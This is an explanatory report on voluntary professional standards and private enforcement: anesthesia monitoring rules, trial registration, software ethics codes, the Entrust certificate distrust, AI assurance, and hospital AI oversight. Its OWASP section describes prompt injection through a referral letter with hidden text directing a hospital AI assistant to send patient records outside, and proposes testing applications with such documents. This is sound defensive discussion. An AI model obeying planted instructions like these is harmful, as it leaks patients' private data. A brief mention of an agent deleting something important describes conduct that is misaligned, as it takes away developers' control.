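Nuclear operators had reason to listen to INPO because their insurer could read its reports. Two reforms in medicine also began without a law. A malpractice insurer helped start the first, one of medicine's best-known safety reforms, in which American anesthesiologists adopted rules in the 1980s for monitoring unconscious patients. Later, medical journals got organizers to list clinical trials in a public register by refusing to publish unregistered ones.

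### How an insurer's complaint led to rules at Harvard

A patient under general anesthesia often depends on a machine to breathe. If a hose comes loose, or the breathing tube goes into the esophagus instead of the windpipe, the brain can run out of oxygen within minutes. Schepers (1988), in *Preventing Malpractice*, collected estimates that anesthesia killed 2,000 to 5,000 of the roughly 20 million Americans who received it each year. Physicians at Harvard thought most of these deaths were preventable. Human error, including lapses of attention by otherwise competent people, was the cause cited most often in a review of 308 anesthesia claims from the late 1970s.

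Eichhorn (2024) recalls in *APSF 2023 Pierce Memorial Lecture* that Harvard's malpractice insurer raised these costly accidents with the heads of anesthesia at the nine teaching hospitals. Anesthesiologists made up 3% of the faculty but accounted for 12% of the insurer's payouts. Because the Harvard medical community owned the insurer, the insurer had more to gain from preventing accidents than from dropping its anesthesiologists.

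John Eichhorn chaired a committee that studied all of Harvard's anesthesia claims from 1976 to 1984. Most of the catastrophes involved a breathing problem that nobody had noticed in time. The committee responded with a short set of mandatory rules. Ellison Pierce, who headed one of the nine departments, writes in *ASA Monitoring Guidelines* (2002) that each department head had to approve the rules, with the agreement of most of the department's clinicians. He remembers considerable debate and dates the adoption to March 1985, while Eichhorn dates it to July 1. In *Standards for Patient Monitoring During Anesthesia at Harvard Medical School* (1986), Eichhorn, Cooper and colleagues wrote that they had expected resistance but met none.

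Anesthesiologists elsewhere had the same insurance problem. Commercial insurers had begun leaving the malpractice market in the mid-1970s, and in many areas anesthesiologists paid two to three times the average premium for physicians. In April 1982 ABC broadcast a program about anesthesia accidents, "The Deep Sleep: 6000 Will Die or Suffer Brain Damage." Pierce says patients arriving for surgery asked about it for months. He became president of the American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA) in 1984 and started a committee on standards. Eichhorn brought the Harvard rules to the committee, and the society adopted a similar national set on October 21, 1986.

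The profession also wanted to keep control of its own work. In *From the Literature*, a summary of the Harvard paper for fellow anesthesiologists, Hornbein (1987) warned that outsiders trying to control the cost and quality of care might impose "potentially unpalatable authority." He recommended the Harvard rules as a creative response from within the profession. Critics of voluntary codes would recognize this motive, but the rules were unusually demanding for their time.

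### What the rules required minute by minute

| What the Harvard rules required | When |
|---|---|
| An anesthesiologist or nurse-anesthetist in the room | Throughout |
| Measuring blood pressure and heart rate | At least every five minutes |
| Displaying the heart's electrical activity | Continuously |
| Monitoring breathing and circulation, each by at least one listed method | Continuously during general anesthesia |
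| An alarm that detects a disconnected breathing hose | Whenever a ventilator is breathing for the patient |
| An oxygen analyzer with a low-oxygen alarm | Whenever an anesthesia machine supplies general anesthesia |
| A means of taking the patient's temperature | Within reach during general anesthesia |

Staying in the room was not yet universal practice when the standards required it. Eichhorn (2020), in *ASA 1986 Monitoring Standards Launched New Era of Care, Improved Patient Safety*, recalls that some practitioners still left a patient on a ventilator while they took a break or fetched equipment, and that others checked the patient about every five minutes and did a crossword puzzle in between.

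Hospitals could meet much of the standard cheaply. Feeling the patient's pulse counted as continuous monitoring of circulation, and watching the bag on the breathing circuit counted as monitoring of breathing. In unusual circumstances the anesthesiologist could skip the blood pressure readings or the oxygen analyzer, but had to write the reason in the patient's chart, where a department head, an insurer or a plaintiff's lawyer could read it.

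The national standards were precise enough to distinguish "continual" (repeated frequently) from "continuous" (without interruption). They encouraged two new devices but required neither. A pulse oximeter estimates the oxygen in the blood through a sensor, usually clipped to a finger, and a capnograph measures the carbon dioxide the patient breathes out, which shows whether the breathing tube is in the windpipe. Some anesthesiologists wanted to make oximeters compulsory at once. The committee waited because many hospitals didn't have oximeters yet, then required them in its first revision, in 1989.

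Both groups chose the word "standards" over "guidelines." A guideline can persuade a court, but Eichhorn thought that an anesthesiologist who willfully ignored a published standard and injured a patient would certainly lose the lawsuit.

### Whether the rules prevented accidents

Eichhorn tested the Harvard rules in a 1989 study of about a million healthy surgical patients at the nine hospitals from 1976 to 1988. He found 11 major accidents due solely to anesthesia. Islam and Auerbach report in their review, *The Impact Of Intraoperative Monitoring On Patient Safety*, that eight were judged preventable because the patient had not received enough air or oxygen. Only one of the 11 happened after the rules took effect, but the difference was not statistically significant.

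How surprising this result is depends on how many of the million operations came after the rules. *Anesthesiologists' Malpractice Premiums Declining*, an article in the newsletter of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF), which Pierce led, reports some 280,000 anesthetics at Harvard between August 1985 and early 1989. That suggests that roughly a quarter of Eichhorn's cases came after the rules.

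| Period | Approximate cases | Major accidents | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rules | 750,000 | 10 | 1 in 75,000 |
| After the rules | 250,000 | 1 | 1 in 250,000 |

If the rules had made no difference, each accident would have had about a one-in-four chance of falling in the later period, so about three of the 11 would be expected there. The probability of seeing one or none would be (3/4)¹¹ + 11 × (1/4) × (3/4)¹⁰, or about 20%. This depends somewhat on the estimate that a quarter of the cases came after the rules. If only 20% did, the probability is 32%, and if 30% did, it is 11%. All three probabilities are above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

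The one later accident happened in August 1985, a month after the date Eichhorn gives for the rules, when staff may still have been getting used to them. If the comparison started in September instead, the later period would have no accidents, which would happen by chance about 4% of the time. But choosing the starting date after seeing when the accidents happened can make an ineffective program look effective.

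Insurance records cover more physicians. The association that insured much of the rest of Massachusetts had 27 major claims over oxygen deprivation in the 18 months before the end of 1986, and none in 1988. Luck can't plausibly explain a drop from 18 a year to zero. In a national study from the 1970s, anesthesia produced about 3.5% of malpractice claims and 11% of their cost. By 1989, anesthesia's share of claims at St. Paul, a large insurer, was still 3.5%, but its share of the cost had fallen to 3.6%. The 1970s and 1989 figures come from different sources, but they suggest that patients were still suing as often, but over much milder injuries.

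Premiums for Harvard's anesthesiologists fell by 66% between 1986 and 1991. Eichhorn treats this as a form of proof, since actuaries are "inherently not charitable." The insurers clearly believed the risk had fallen, but their belief doesn't establish why. Premiums can also drop because better records help physicians win lawsuits.

### Other explanations for safer anesthesia

Anesthesia accidents seem to have been falling before most anesthesiologists had standards to follow. APSF's *Good News and Bad News on Safety* (1987) reported anecdotal evidence of a significant decline over "several years," and the national standards were then less than a year old. Islam and Auerbach cite estimates of about 5,000 deaths a year from general anesthesia in the United States in the 1970s and about half as many in the 1980s. The lower estimate dates from 1985, so it can't reflect the standards the ASA adopted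 in 1986.

Safer drugs, better training and new equipment arrived in the same period. The profession also ran a broad safety campaign that included training videos and a study of closed malpractice claims. In a letter titled *Risk Manager Notes Improvement in Anesthesia Losses*, Holzer (1989), an executive at Harvard's insurer, gave much of the credit to the foundation and its members, whose work went well beyond the monitoring rules.

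Moller and colleagues tested one of the new devices, the pulse oximeter, in a randomized trial of 20,802 surgical patients. The oximeter revealed more episodes of low oxygen, but patients monitored with it had no fewer deaths or complications than those without it. Islam and Auerbach conclude that the benefit may be too small for any feasible trial to detect. If anesthesia killed one patient in 10,000, it would have killed only about two in this trial, so preventing every such death would have made no visible difference to the total.

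It is also hard to say how far deaths have fallen since. Anesthesia may now kill about one healthy patient in 400,000, perhaps a tenth of the rate in the early 1980s. But the figure depends heavily on which deaths are attributed to anesthesia. A British study that Schepers cites found that anesthesia was the sole cause of death for one patient in 10,000 but may have contributed to the death of one in 1,700. Comparing deaths to which anesthesia may have contributed in one decade with deaths it caused alone in another would show a sixfold improvement even if nothing had changed.

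The evidence that conduct changed is stronger. Islam and Auerbach found that virtually all American anesthesiologists followed the standards although no regulation required it. They give no measured rate of compliance, and Eichhorn says that a majority were already doing much of what the standards called for in their own way. The standards probably mattered most for the rest. Hornbein noted that insurance data showed no basic monitoring in many cases that ended in an accident.

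### How journal editors got researchers to register trials

A drug company can make a poor drug look good by running five trials and publishing only the best one. It can also choose which results to emphasize after seeing them. Suppose a useless drug is tested on 20 unrelated measures, each with a 5% chance of showing a difference by luck. The probability that at least one shows a difference is 64%. If the company has to name one main measure in advance, called the primary outcome, the probability that this measure shows a difference is 5%. A public register lets readers see which trials exist and what each was designed to measure.

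Researchers had asked for such registers since the 1980s. The US government opened ClinicalTrials.gov in 2000, but the law behind it covered only certain trials of treatments for serious or life-threatening conditions. Concern about undisclosed risks of the painkiller Vioxx and the antidepressant Paxil then increased the demand for openness. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose 12 member journals included *The Lancet*, *JAMA* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, announced that its journals would not consider unregistered trials for publication. Trials already under way had until September 13, 2005 to register.

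Zarin, Tse and Ide (2005), in *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005*, found that the number of entries rose by 73%, from 13,153 to 22,714, in the under five months spanning the deadline, with a spike in the weeks around September 13. The table shows who registered the trials that tested a treatment. It excludes studies that only observed patients.

| Who registered the trial | May 20, 2005 | October 11, 2005 | Increase |
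|---|---|---|---|
| US federal agencies | 8,688 | 9,796 | 13% |
| Companies | 2,064 | 4,734 | 129% |
| Universities, foundations and others | 273 | 4,825 | Almost 18-fold |

This is much better evidence than we have for anesthesia. Registrations spiked around the editors' deadline, which public anger about Vioxx doesn't explain, though it might have encouraged registration in general. Federal agencies had already registered thousands of trials, so the rule required little more of them, and their registrations barely changed. University researchers, whose careers depend on publication, had registered very few and responded most. Companies also registered trials that the law didn't cover. Their entries for studies outside the FDA's system for experimental drugs rose from 77 to 1,348.

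Part of the surge was a backlog of trials that had started earlier, but registrations continued. *Update on Trials Registration* (Laine, Horton and colleagues, 2007), the editors' review of their own policy, reported that the register held over 40,000 trials by April 2007 and was gaining more than 200 a week. Scores of other journals had adopted the rule by then. Later growth is harder to credit to the editors alone because a US law passed in 2007 made registration compulsory for many trials.

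### The part of the rule that companies could ignore

The editors also expected useful entries that included the trial's primary outcome. The register made that field optional for companies, and its staff did not reject entries without it. In the months when the number of registered trials jumped, companies left the field blank in 24% of their 2,670 new entries.

| Company | New entries that named a primary outcome |
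|---|---|
| Wyeth | 53 of 53 |
| Pfizer | 221 of 224 |
| GlaxoSmithKline | 63 of 66 |
| Sanofi-Aventis | 19 of 45 |
| Merck | 9 of 46 |
| Novartis | 8 of 239 |
| Hoffmann–La Roche | 0 of 13 |

Pfizer filled in the field almost every time, so it can't have been very difficult. Novartis left more than a third of all the blanks. Zarin and colleagues suggest that companies differed in how much they were comfortable disclosing. Even among the 657 entries from the ten largest companies that named an outcome, 17% were too vague to be of much use.

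Companies had also been hiding the names of the drugs they were testing. The law required them to fill in the field for the drug's name but didn't say how specific the entry had to be. In May 2005, Merck gave no specific name or serial number for 120 of its 132 trials of drugs and vaccines. By October it had corrected nearly all of these entries, but GlaxoSmithKline still had vague entries for 21% of its trials and Pfizer for 11%. A company could therefore be open about its outcomes and still not name its drugs.

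An editor could still have rejected a trial with a blank or vague entry, and Laine and colleagues repeated that such an entry did not meet the policy. But an editor can confirm in seconds that a trial has a registration number. To check that the article reports the outcome registered years earlier, the editor has to compare two documents and know the subject.

Journals often failed to check whether trials were registered on time and whether the published outcomes matched the registered ones. *Comparison of Registered and Published Primary Outcomes in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Mathieu, Boutron and colleagues, 2009) examined 323 trials in three specialties from leading journals, not all of which belonged to the editors' committee. Only 147 of the trials had been registered with a clear primary outcome before they ended, which was a lenient test because the editors' rule called for registration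 before the first patient enrolled. The researchers found no registration for another 89, and 45 had been registered only after the trial was over. Among the 147, the published primary outcome differed from the registered one in 46.

Registering a trial after its results are known can hide what the rule was meant to reveal. The number of registry entries, which rose sharply in 2005, includes these late registrations. It also doesn't measure whether fewer patients took harmful or useless drugs as a result of the rule.

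### Why some medical rules were easier to enforce

The anesthesia rules and the demand for a registration number both specified an act that someone else could verify. Anyone reading a chart, for example, could see whether blood pressure had been recorded every five minutes. The person checking could also withhold something valuable. Researchers needed the journals, and anesthesiologists feared losing affordable insurance or being unable to defend themselves in court. The primary outcome field was nearly as specific, but in 2005 nobody routinely refused trials that left it blank.

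Physicians have found it much harder to police each other's competence. Schepers writes that when they considered a colleague unsafe, they traditionally had a quiet talk with him, then stopped sending him patients or covering for him when he was away. This worked only if he cared what they thought, and they could use the same methods against anyone who reported a colleague. Physicians who shunned a colleague also risked a lawsuit. Timothy Patrick, a physician in Oregon, left a local clinic to practice on his own, and its doctors refused to work with him and took part in proceedings against him at the hospital. He sued them under antitrust law and won $2.2 million. An appeals court overturned the award in 1986, but the Supreme Court ruled for Patrick in 1988. By then Congress had given physicians who review their colleagues in good faith some protection from such suits.

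A written standard avoids much of this trouble, because a department head can ask why a chart has no blood pressure readings without judging a rival's ability. But it helps only with the conduct it covers. The anesthesia rules cost the profession little, and Schepers points out that they didn't limit how many operating rooms one anesthesiologist could supervise at a time. An anesthesiologist could earn more by loosely supervising several nurse-anesthetists than by staying with one patient, and an earlier study had attributed some accidents to supervisors with too many cases. The ASA's official policy was that its members' payment arrangements were not a matter of professional ethics.

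Schepers also worried that other specialties would copy the idea by writing down whatever they already did, and that the public would assume a specialty was safe because it had standards. Anesthesiologists avoided merely recording existing practice, at first by forbidding habits that some members still had and later by requiring the new monitors.

The threat of lawsuits may have made the standards effective, but it also discourages the ASA from writing more of them. Pierce recalls that many practitioners expected any standard to help plaintiffs' lawyers, and says this didn't happen. Eichhorn nevertheless thinks the ASA is highly unlikely ever to issue another detailed standard of care, partly because the legal consequences are so great. The society now mostly publishes "practice parameters" after long reviews of the evidence, though some lawyers treat those as standards.

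## Software: a code of ethics, licensing and the rules for web certificates

An anesthesiologist who ignores the profession's standards risks losing a lawsuit or access to affordable insurance. Most software developers face no such personal risk, because their employers usually pay for their mistakes and few developers hold a license. Their largest professional society, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), adopted a code of ethics in 1972 and updated it in 2018. *Can a Code of Ethics Influence Ethical Decision Making In Software Engineering?* (2019), an article by the National Society of Professional Engineers, quotes one of the code's requirements, to "design and implement systems that are robustly and usably secure." The ACM can expel members who ignore the code but can't stop anyone from writing software.

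### An experiment on the computing code

McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested whether reading the code affects what developers say they would do. They recruited 63 undergraduates from a software engineering course and 105 American professionals with at least five years of experience. All imagined they had just joined a fictional company as lead developer. The researchers told about half, chosen at random, that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. They told the others it rested on the ACM code, showed them a short version and gave them a link to the full text.

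Everyone then read 11 scenarios and chose between two actions or answered "unsure." Seven came from dilemmas that developers had posted on an online forum, and four from an earlier study of business students. One resembled a dispute between the self-driving car company Waymo and its competitor Uber, which began after an engineer took Waymo's code home. In it, participants could download data to a personal hard drive to keep working at home or stay late at the office. Another was about writing software to evade a test, as Volkswagen had done to get its diesel cars through emissions inspections.

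| | With the code | Without the code |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals who would take the data home | 5 of 49 (10%) | 6 of 56 (11%) |
| Students who would take the data home | 0 of 29 | 1 of 34 (3%) |
| Professionals who would write the cheating software | 21 of 49 (43%) | 21 of 56 (38%) |
| Students who would write the cheating software | 5 of 29 (17%) | 7 of 34 (21%) |

The researchers found no statistically significant difference between those who had seen the code and those who had not in any of the 11 scenarios, for students or professionals. Hardly anyone wanted to take the data home, so the code could have changed few answers in that scenario. It could have changed many more in the cheating scenario, where two-fifths of the professionals were willing to write the software. That share was slightly higher among those who had seen the code.

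A study of this size could still have missed a useful effect. In the cheating scenario, the 95% confidence interval for the code's effect on professionals runs from a 13-point drop to a 24-point rise in willingness to cheat. A code that dissuaded one developer in ten from cheating would be well worth having, and the study could easily have produced these results even if the code had that effect. The gap was larger in a scenario about intellectual property, where 71% of the professionals with the code chose a particular answer, compared with 50% of those without it. But one such gap among 11 scenarios may be due to chance, and it was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for making so many comparisons.

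The control group had also heard that ethics mattered to the company, so the experiment compared the code with a general reminder. A comparison with no reminder might have produced a different result. Reading a code for a few minutes is also very different from discussing it through years of training, or working for a manager who supports people when they cite it.

The participants also had nothing at stake. A developer who refuses a real order may lose her job, so people might behave worse at work than they say they would. But a code may also be most useful in that situation, because it gives the developer a reason to refuse that isn't merely personal. At Volkswagen, engineers raised objections with their managers but didn't take them to the authorities.

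None of the 19 students who afterwards mentioned the Volkswagen scandal had agreed to write the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44. McNamara and colleagues suggest that news stories may influence developers more than a code does. But students who follow such news may already have been more concerned about ethics.

### What later research found among AI practitioners

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment directly. Earlier experiments in other fields had mixed results: several found that people who had a code made fewer unethical decisions, while others found no effect. Researchers studying people who build AI have mostly asked them about their work. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies, of which 106 used interviews and only two were controlled experiments.

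The review found changes since 2019. In the early studies, many practitioners had never tested a system for unfair treatment of particular groups, or had done so only after a public complaint. Since 2023 more of them have reported regular procedures, and at some companies documenting a model's behavior counts toward an employee's performance targets. But more than 120 of the studies found that practitioners lacked the necessary expertise, and more than 120 found that companies gave this work a low priority. Some practitioners ran every fairness measure in a software toolkit without understanding them, then picked some of the measures to argue that their model was fair. This is symbolic adoption, although they may not have realized it.

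Part of the improvement may have come from researchers interviewing different kinds of people. Companies have created specialist jobs in responsible AI, and a specialist is likely to describe better procedures than the ordinary developers who answered questions in 2019. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft, one of the companies whose tools it discusses.

Smaller studies suggest why codes have been hard to apply in daily work. *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025) notes that frameworks like the ACM's often lack guidance developers can act on. For *An Empirical Study on Decision-Making Aspects in Responsible Software Engineering for AI* (2025), Rani, Mohammadi and colleagues interviewed seven practitioners and surveyed 51, and concluded that companies do not sufficiently apply ethical guidelines. The AI ethics staff interviewed for *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) had limited ability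 to change products. They could get some changes made by presenting them as legal compliance or quality control, but this did not work for many of their other concerns.

Developers now also write rules for the AI agents that help them program, in files that the agent reads before it starts. Many of these files are public, so researchers can study the rules directly instead of surveying developers. *Ethics by Configuration* (2026) analyzed 40,079 such files from 8,893 software projects and found statements related to ethical principles in 39.4% of them. Most of these rules protect people involved in developing the software. Rules about accountability usually require the agent to stop and wait for a human's approval. Rules about fairness mainly concern accessibility and translation, and the researchers found none about discrimination in the 702 examples they read closely.

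These files are better evidence than a company's published principles, because developers write them for use in their own work. But they don't show whether agents follow the instructions, or whether a developer who requires approval before an agent deletes files is motivated by ethics or only wants to avoid losing the files.

### Why few software engineers need a license

Structural engineers in the United States work under much stricter conditions than software developers. The structural plans for a large building generally need a licensed professional's signature and seal before the local government will permit construction. After two walkways in a Kansas City hotel collapsed in 1981 and killed 114 people, Missouri revoked the licenses of two engineers responsible for the design. The seal also gives an engineer some power over her employer. If she refuses to seal a design she considers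 unsafe, the employer can't give the job to someone without a license. A software developer who refuses to write a dangerous program has no such power, because any willing colleague can write it.

Companies can usually release a program without telling any official who designed it, so most developers have no reason to get a license. Some engineers tried to change this, and in 1998 Texas became the first state to license software engineers, according to NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018). The ACM opposed licensing at the time as premature. In 2006, Texas stopped granting these licenses on experience alone. Candidates then had to pass an exam in another branch of engineering because there was no software engineering exam.

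The Texas licensing board developed a software exam with NSPE and two organizations of electrical and computer engineers. C+S Engineer reports that ten state licensing boards wrote letters in support. NCEES, the national council that runs engineering exams, first offered the exam in 2013, but only 81 people took it in its first five sittings. In April 2017 it had 15 first-time candidates, compared with 317 for the chemical engineering exam. In February 2018 NCEES decided to discontinue the exam after April 2019.

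Tim Miller, the council's director of exam services, told NSPE that it was hard to get people to take an exam if the state boards weren't regulating the profession. The ten boards' letters had taken little effort, and they didn't reserve any work for licensed software engineers.

Requiring licenses for software engineers might not have worked well either. An engineer can approve a building's plans before construction starts, but a company may change its software every day, so an approved version could be out of date within a week. It would also be impossible for one person to check the work of a thousand developers. Licensing would make more sense for narrower tasks, such as approving the safety controls of a medical device, where one person could take responsibility for the decision.

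### From a missing link to exclusion from the web

Web browser makers enforce rules on another part of the software industry without licensing anyone. A website certificate is a digital document in which an issuer vouches that an encryption key belongs to the website named in it. A browser checks the certificate before sending passwords or other private data, so that a criminal can't easily pose as the user's bank.

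Browser makers and certificate issuers, known as certification authorities (CAs), agree on security rules in a consortium called the CA/Browser Forum. Each browser maker keeps its own list of the issuers it trusts and can remove one that breaks the rules, though the Forum itself doesn't punish issuers.

In March 2024 an outsider alerted Entrust, an American certificate issuer, to a fault in about 26,668 of its certificates. Mozilla's *CA/Entrust Issues*, a record kept by the maker of the Firefox browser, explains that the certificates lacked a required link to Entrust's statement of its practices. Entrust had five days to revoke them (cancel them before they expired). Instead, it kept issuing certificates with the same fault and proposed that the Forum change the rule. It argued that the omission harmed nobody's security, while revoking the certificates would disrupt its customers. Members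 of Mozilla's public discussion group objected strongly. Entrust gave in, but by May 1 it had revoked only 55% of the certificates.

Entrust had made similar mistakes in 2020 and had promised to revoke faulty certificates on time. In May 2024 Mozilla told the company that the new faults were relatively minor at first, but that its poor response had made matters much worse. Mozilla asked for a report with measurable commitments by June 7. Entrust delivered it on time, but several people in the discussion group found it vague. One complained that a new "change control board," which Entrust listed as a completed improvement, was basically "we made a list of some people."

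On June 27 Google announced that its Chrome browser would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) cites six years of compliance failures and unmet promises to improve. From November 12, Chrome would show a full-page warning to anyone visiting a website with a newly issued Entrust certificate. Mozilla chose a cutoff of November 30, according to SSLMate's *Entrust Distrust More Disruptive Than Intended*. Entrust called Google's decision disappointing in *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement* (2024). It said that it had misread the Forum's rules and that the further errors it made while fixing the problem were unrelated to security.

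Few websites would pay for a certificate that drives visitors away. In January 2025 Entrust (2025) announced that it had sold its public certificate business to Sectigo, another issuer. Entrust completed the handover that September.

### Why browser makers can punish, and who can check them

A browser maker can exclude an issuer by changing its own product, without going to court or holding a vote. Acting alone also avoids most of the antitrust risk that competitors face when they punish someone jointly. An issuer can't escape by resigning from the Forum, because its customers would still need Chrome to accept their certificates.

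Breaches of these rules are also unusually easy to detect. Every visitor's browser receives the website's certificate, so anyone with the right software can check whether it has the required fields. An issuer's mistakes then go into a public record.

Even so, Entrust broke its 2020 promises for four years. Browser makers had reason to hesitate before imposing such a severe penalty, especially since a sudden ban would also have hurt every website that used Entrust. But Chrome had recently gained the ability to reject only certificates issued after a chosen date. Existing certificates could keep working until they expired, at most 398 days after issue, so websites had time to find another issuer. Sparing those websites made Google's threat against issuers more believable.

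Entrust's removal shows that browser makers can act on a breach, but faster revocation of faulty certificates by other issuers would be better evidence of deterrence. Mozilla (2024) counted 25 incidents of late revocation in figures presented that May, so the problem probably wasn't limited to Entrust. It is also hard to know how many attacks the rules prevent. The missing links broke a rule, but nobody had shown that a criminal could exploit them.

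Such power could be misused. Google issues certificates itself, so it decides whether some of its competitors can stay in business, and an excluded issuer has no independent tribunal to appeal to. The effects can also reach beyond one browser. DigiCert (2025), a rival issuer that stood to gain customers from Entrust's exit, points out that many versions of the Linux operating system rely on Mozilla's software for checking certificates. When Mozilla stops trusting an issuer, the decision can affect system updates and other programs whose users had no say in it.

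Participants in Mozilla's discussion group argued over how far this power should reach. One wanted Mozilla to stop issuers from charging extra for tools that renew certificates automatically, because these tools make it easier to replace faulty certificates quickly. Another replied that Mozilla would be "fiddling with the market" and that customers could punish Entrust by leaving. A third, Mike Shaver, answered that Mozilla existed to protect users from the market. Market pressure alone could reward lenient issuers, because website owners choose the issuer and may prefer one that never cancels a certificate at a busy time, while their visitors bear the risk.

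The browser makers face some checks. They compete with one another, decide separately and draw on the same public evidence, so an unjustified exclusion would be easy to notice. Companies can also set Chrome to keep trusting Entrust certificates on their own networks. But these checks depend on browser makers continuing to explain their decisions, which no law requires.

### Attempts to make AI assurance a profession

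Most rules for AI are harder to check than a field in a certificate, so checking them takes skilled people. Some companies already sell this service, called AI assurance. They measure and evaluate how trustworthy an AI system is and tell others the result. AI assurance includes audits, deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave, and much of the work of the outside assessors some developers now give access to. Over 500 companies in the United Kingdom offer it, though only about 80 specialize in it.

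Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025), in *Going pro?*, examined what it would take to turn AI assurance into a profession. They interviewed 15 people who audit AI, evaluate models, write standards or train auditors, in a joint project of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American nonprofit. The interviewees broadly agreed that an assurance team needs technical skill, legal knowledge and experience of managing risk, but they disagreed about much else, including what counts as an audit. Those with a background in finance wanted to keep the word for a formal examination against set standards, while others used it loosely because clients understood it.

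Nearly all the interviewees wanted common standards, but they largely disagreed about who should write them, and people from several organizations proposed their own organizations. They gave similar answers about who should certify the auditors. An organization can earn money from writing standards and from issuing certificates, so these answers are hard to take as neutral advice.

Interviewees also criticized an existing standard, ISO 42001, which sets out how an organization should manage its AI. An auditor can confirm that a company assesses the effects of its systems without judging whether the assessments are any good. Responsible Care's audits had a similar weakness. One interviewee said that a company could meet some of the standard's requirements with very little work or an enormous amount.

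A precise standard can also fail if it measures the wrong thing. New York City requires employers that use an automated hiring tool to get a yearly bias audit, which compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If the tool advances 30% of men and 24% of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 24 ÷ 30, or 0.8. A tool that chose applicants at random would score close to a perfect 1 but would be useless for finding good employees. Some interviewees thought such a law was still a helpful start because it gets companies used to audits. Others feared that weak standards would turn assurance into a formality and discredit the people who provide it.

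Individual certificates might not attract the best auditors. One interviewee said that many people in the field already had enough expertise not to need another certificate. If these experts don't get certified, people could come to see certificate holders as beginners. The software engineering exam had also failed to attract candidates, because people could do the same work without it. AI also changes quickly enough to make a qualification obsolete. One interviewee estimated that 80% of the methods for evaluating AI agents don't overlap with those for existing generative models.

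Groves and colleagues recommend separate certificates for different specialties, so that an auditor could qualify in technical testing, for example, without becoming an expert in law. Two interviewees thought regulators should be able to act against auditors who violate professional norms. Without such a penalty, an auditor who approves a bad system may lose nothing and may even please the paying client.

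Interviewees saw regulation and market demand as the main forces that could make assurance a profession. They doubted they could count on regulation while governments were moving away from it, and demand for outside assurance had lagged behind supply. Customers may also assume that AI tools have already been checked. In a British survey that the study cites, 53% of respondents wrongly believed that AI tools needed certification before they could go on sale.

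The study helps readers understand the disagreements within the field, but 15 interviews can't show whether professional auditors make AI safer. Researchers could test this by giving certified and uncertified auditors the same flawed system and counting the flaws each group finds.

### Whether developers follow OWASP's list

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit whose volunteers write free security guidance for developers, publishes a list of the ten main risks in applications built on large language models. The first is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the model will read. For example, if a hospital used an AI assistant to summarize referral letters, a letter could contain invisible text telling the assistant to send other patients' records to an outside address. Another risk on the list is giving a model more power than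 it needs. The hospital's assistant would be much less dangerous if it couldn't send email.

It is unclear how many developers follow this advice, and counting downloads or mentions in security policies wouldn't settle the question. Deng and colleagues found that practitioners have adapted other voluntary guidance to their own work, including a Google guidebook and a framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency. Some said the guidebook had alerted them to risks for customers that they had overlooked. Developers may well use OWASP's list in the same way, but these interviews were about other documents.

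Finding a recommended safeguard in an application wouldn't prove that the list was the reason for it either. OWASP advises developers to require human approval for risky actions, and *Ethics by Configuration* found many instructions of this kind. The people who wrote them may have read the list, copied another project's file, or added the instruction after an agent deleted something important.

A better test would be to put hidden instructions in harmless sample documents and count how many applications follow them. Researchers could give the list to randomly chosen development teams, let the others work as usual, and compare the results. A hospital could run its own test with such documents before buying an assistant, and reject any that fails.

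## AI in hospitals: guidance, certification and incident reporting

Hospitals have to test much of their AI themselves, because the FDA reviews only some of it. Several private bodies try to help with the rest. Guidance from the Joint Commission and CHAI has led to a certificate for hospitals. URAC, another independent accreditor, reviews organizations that build or use health AI. The American College of Radiology tracks how imaging tools perform, and ECRI, a patient safety nonprofit, collects reports of errors.

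### Which tools the FDA reviews

Software generally counts as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The FDA has authorized more than 1,000 devices that use AI, most of them for reading medical images. For most of the authorized devices, the maker only had to show that the product was about as safe and effective as a similar one already on sale, which seldom requires a trial to test whether patients do better.

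Congress's 2016 exemption for decision-support software has four conditions. The software must not analyze medical images or signals such as a heart trace. It must work from ordinary medical information, such as diagnoses and test results, and support a health professional's decision instead of advising patients directly. The professional must also be able to check the reasoning behind each recommendation. A readmission score that shows the nurse which past admissions raised a patient's rating has a good claim to the exemption, but the claim is weaker if the score shows only a number. Palmieri and colleagues add that the FDA concentrates on AI that works without a physician's involvement, so a tool can escape review even if its legal status is doubtful. They think the agency would need a much larger budget to review everything.

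*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) estimates that 81% of US hospitals used AI, based on 2,203 hospitals' answers to the American Hospital Association's 2025 technology survey. The table gives the paper's figures for some common uses and the FDA's usual role in each.

| Use of AI | Share of hospitals, 2025 | FDA review |
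|---|---|---|
| Drafting notes from recorded visits | 73% | Usually none |
| Predicting risks for inpatients | 70% | Depends on the design |
| Finding outpatients who need follow-up | 59% | Often none |
| Helping to interpret medical images | 55% | Usually required |
| Simplifying or automating billing | 53% | None |
| Answering patients through a chatbot | 32% | Depends on what it tells them |

A chatbot that diagnoses patients could be a medical device and require review, unlike one that only gives directions to the parking lot. The most common AI tool listens to a visit and drafts the physician's note. It usually isn't reviewed because it counts as record-keeping, but it can leave out an allergy or add a symptom nobody mentioned.

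The boundary between FDA regulation and voluntary oversight may move. In September 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices after hospitals start using them. The American Hospital Association's *AHA details recommendations to FDA on regulatory frameworks for GenAI-enabled medical devices* (2026) reports that on October 19 the association sent the agency advice on possible rules for generative AI, which produces new text or images.

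### Why a tool's warnings are less reliable at some hospitals

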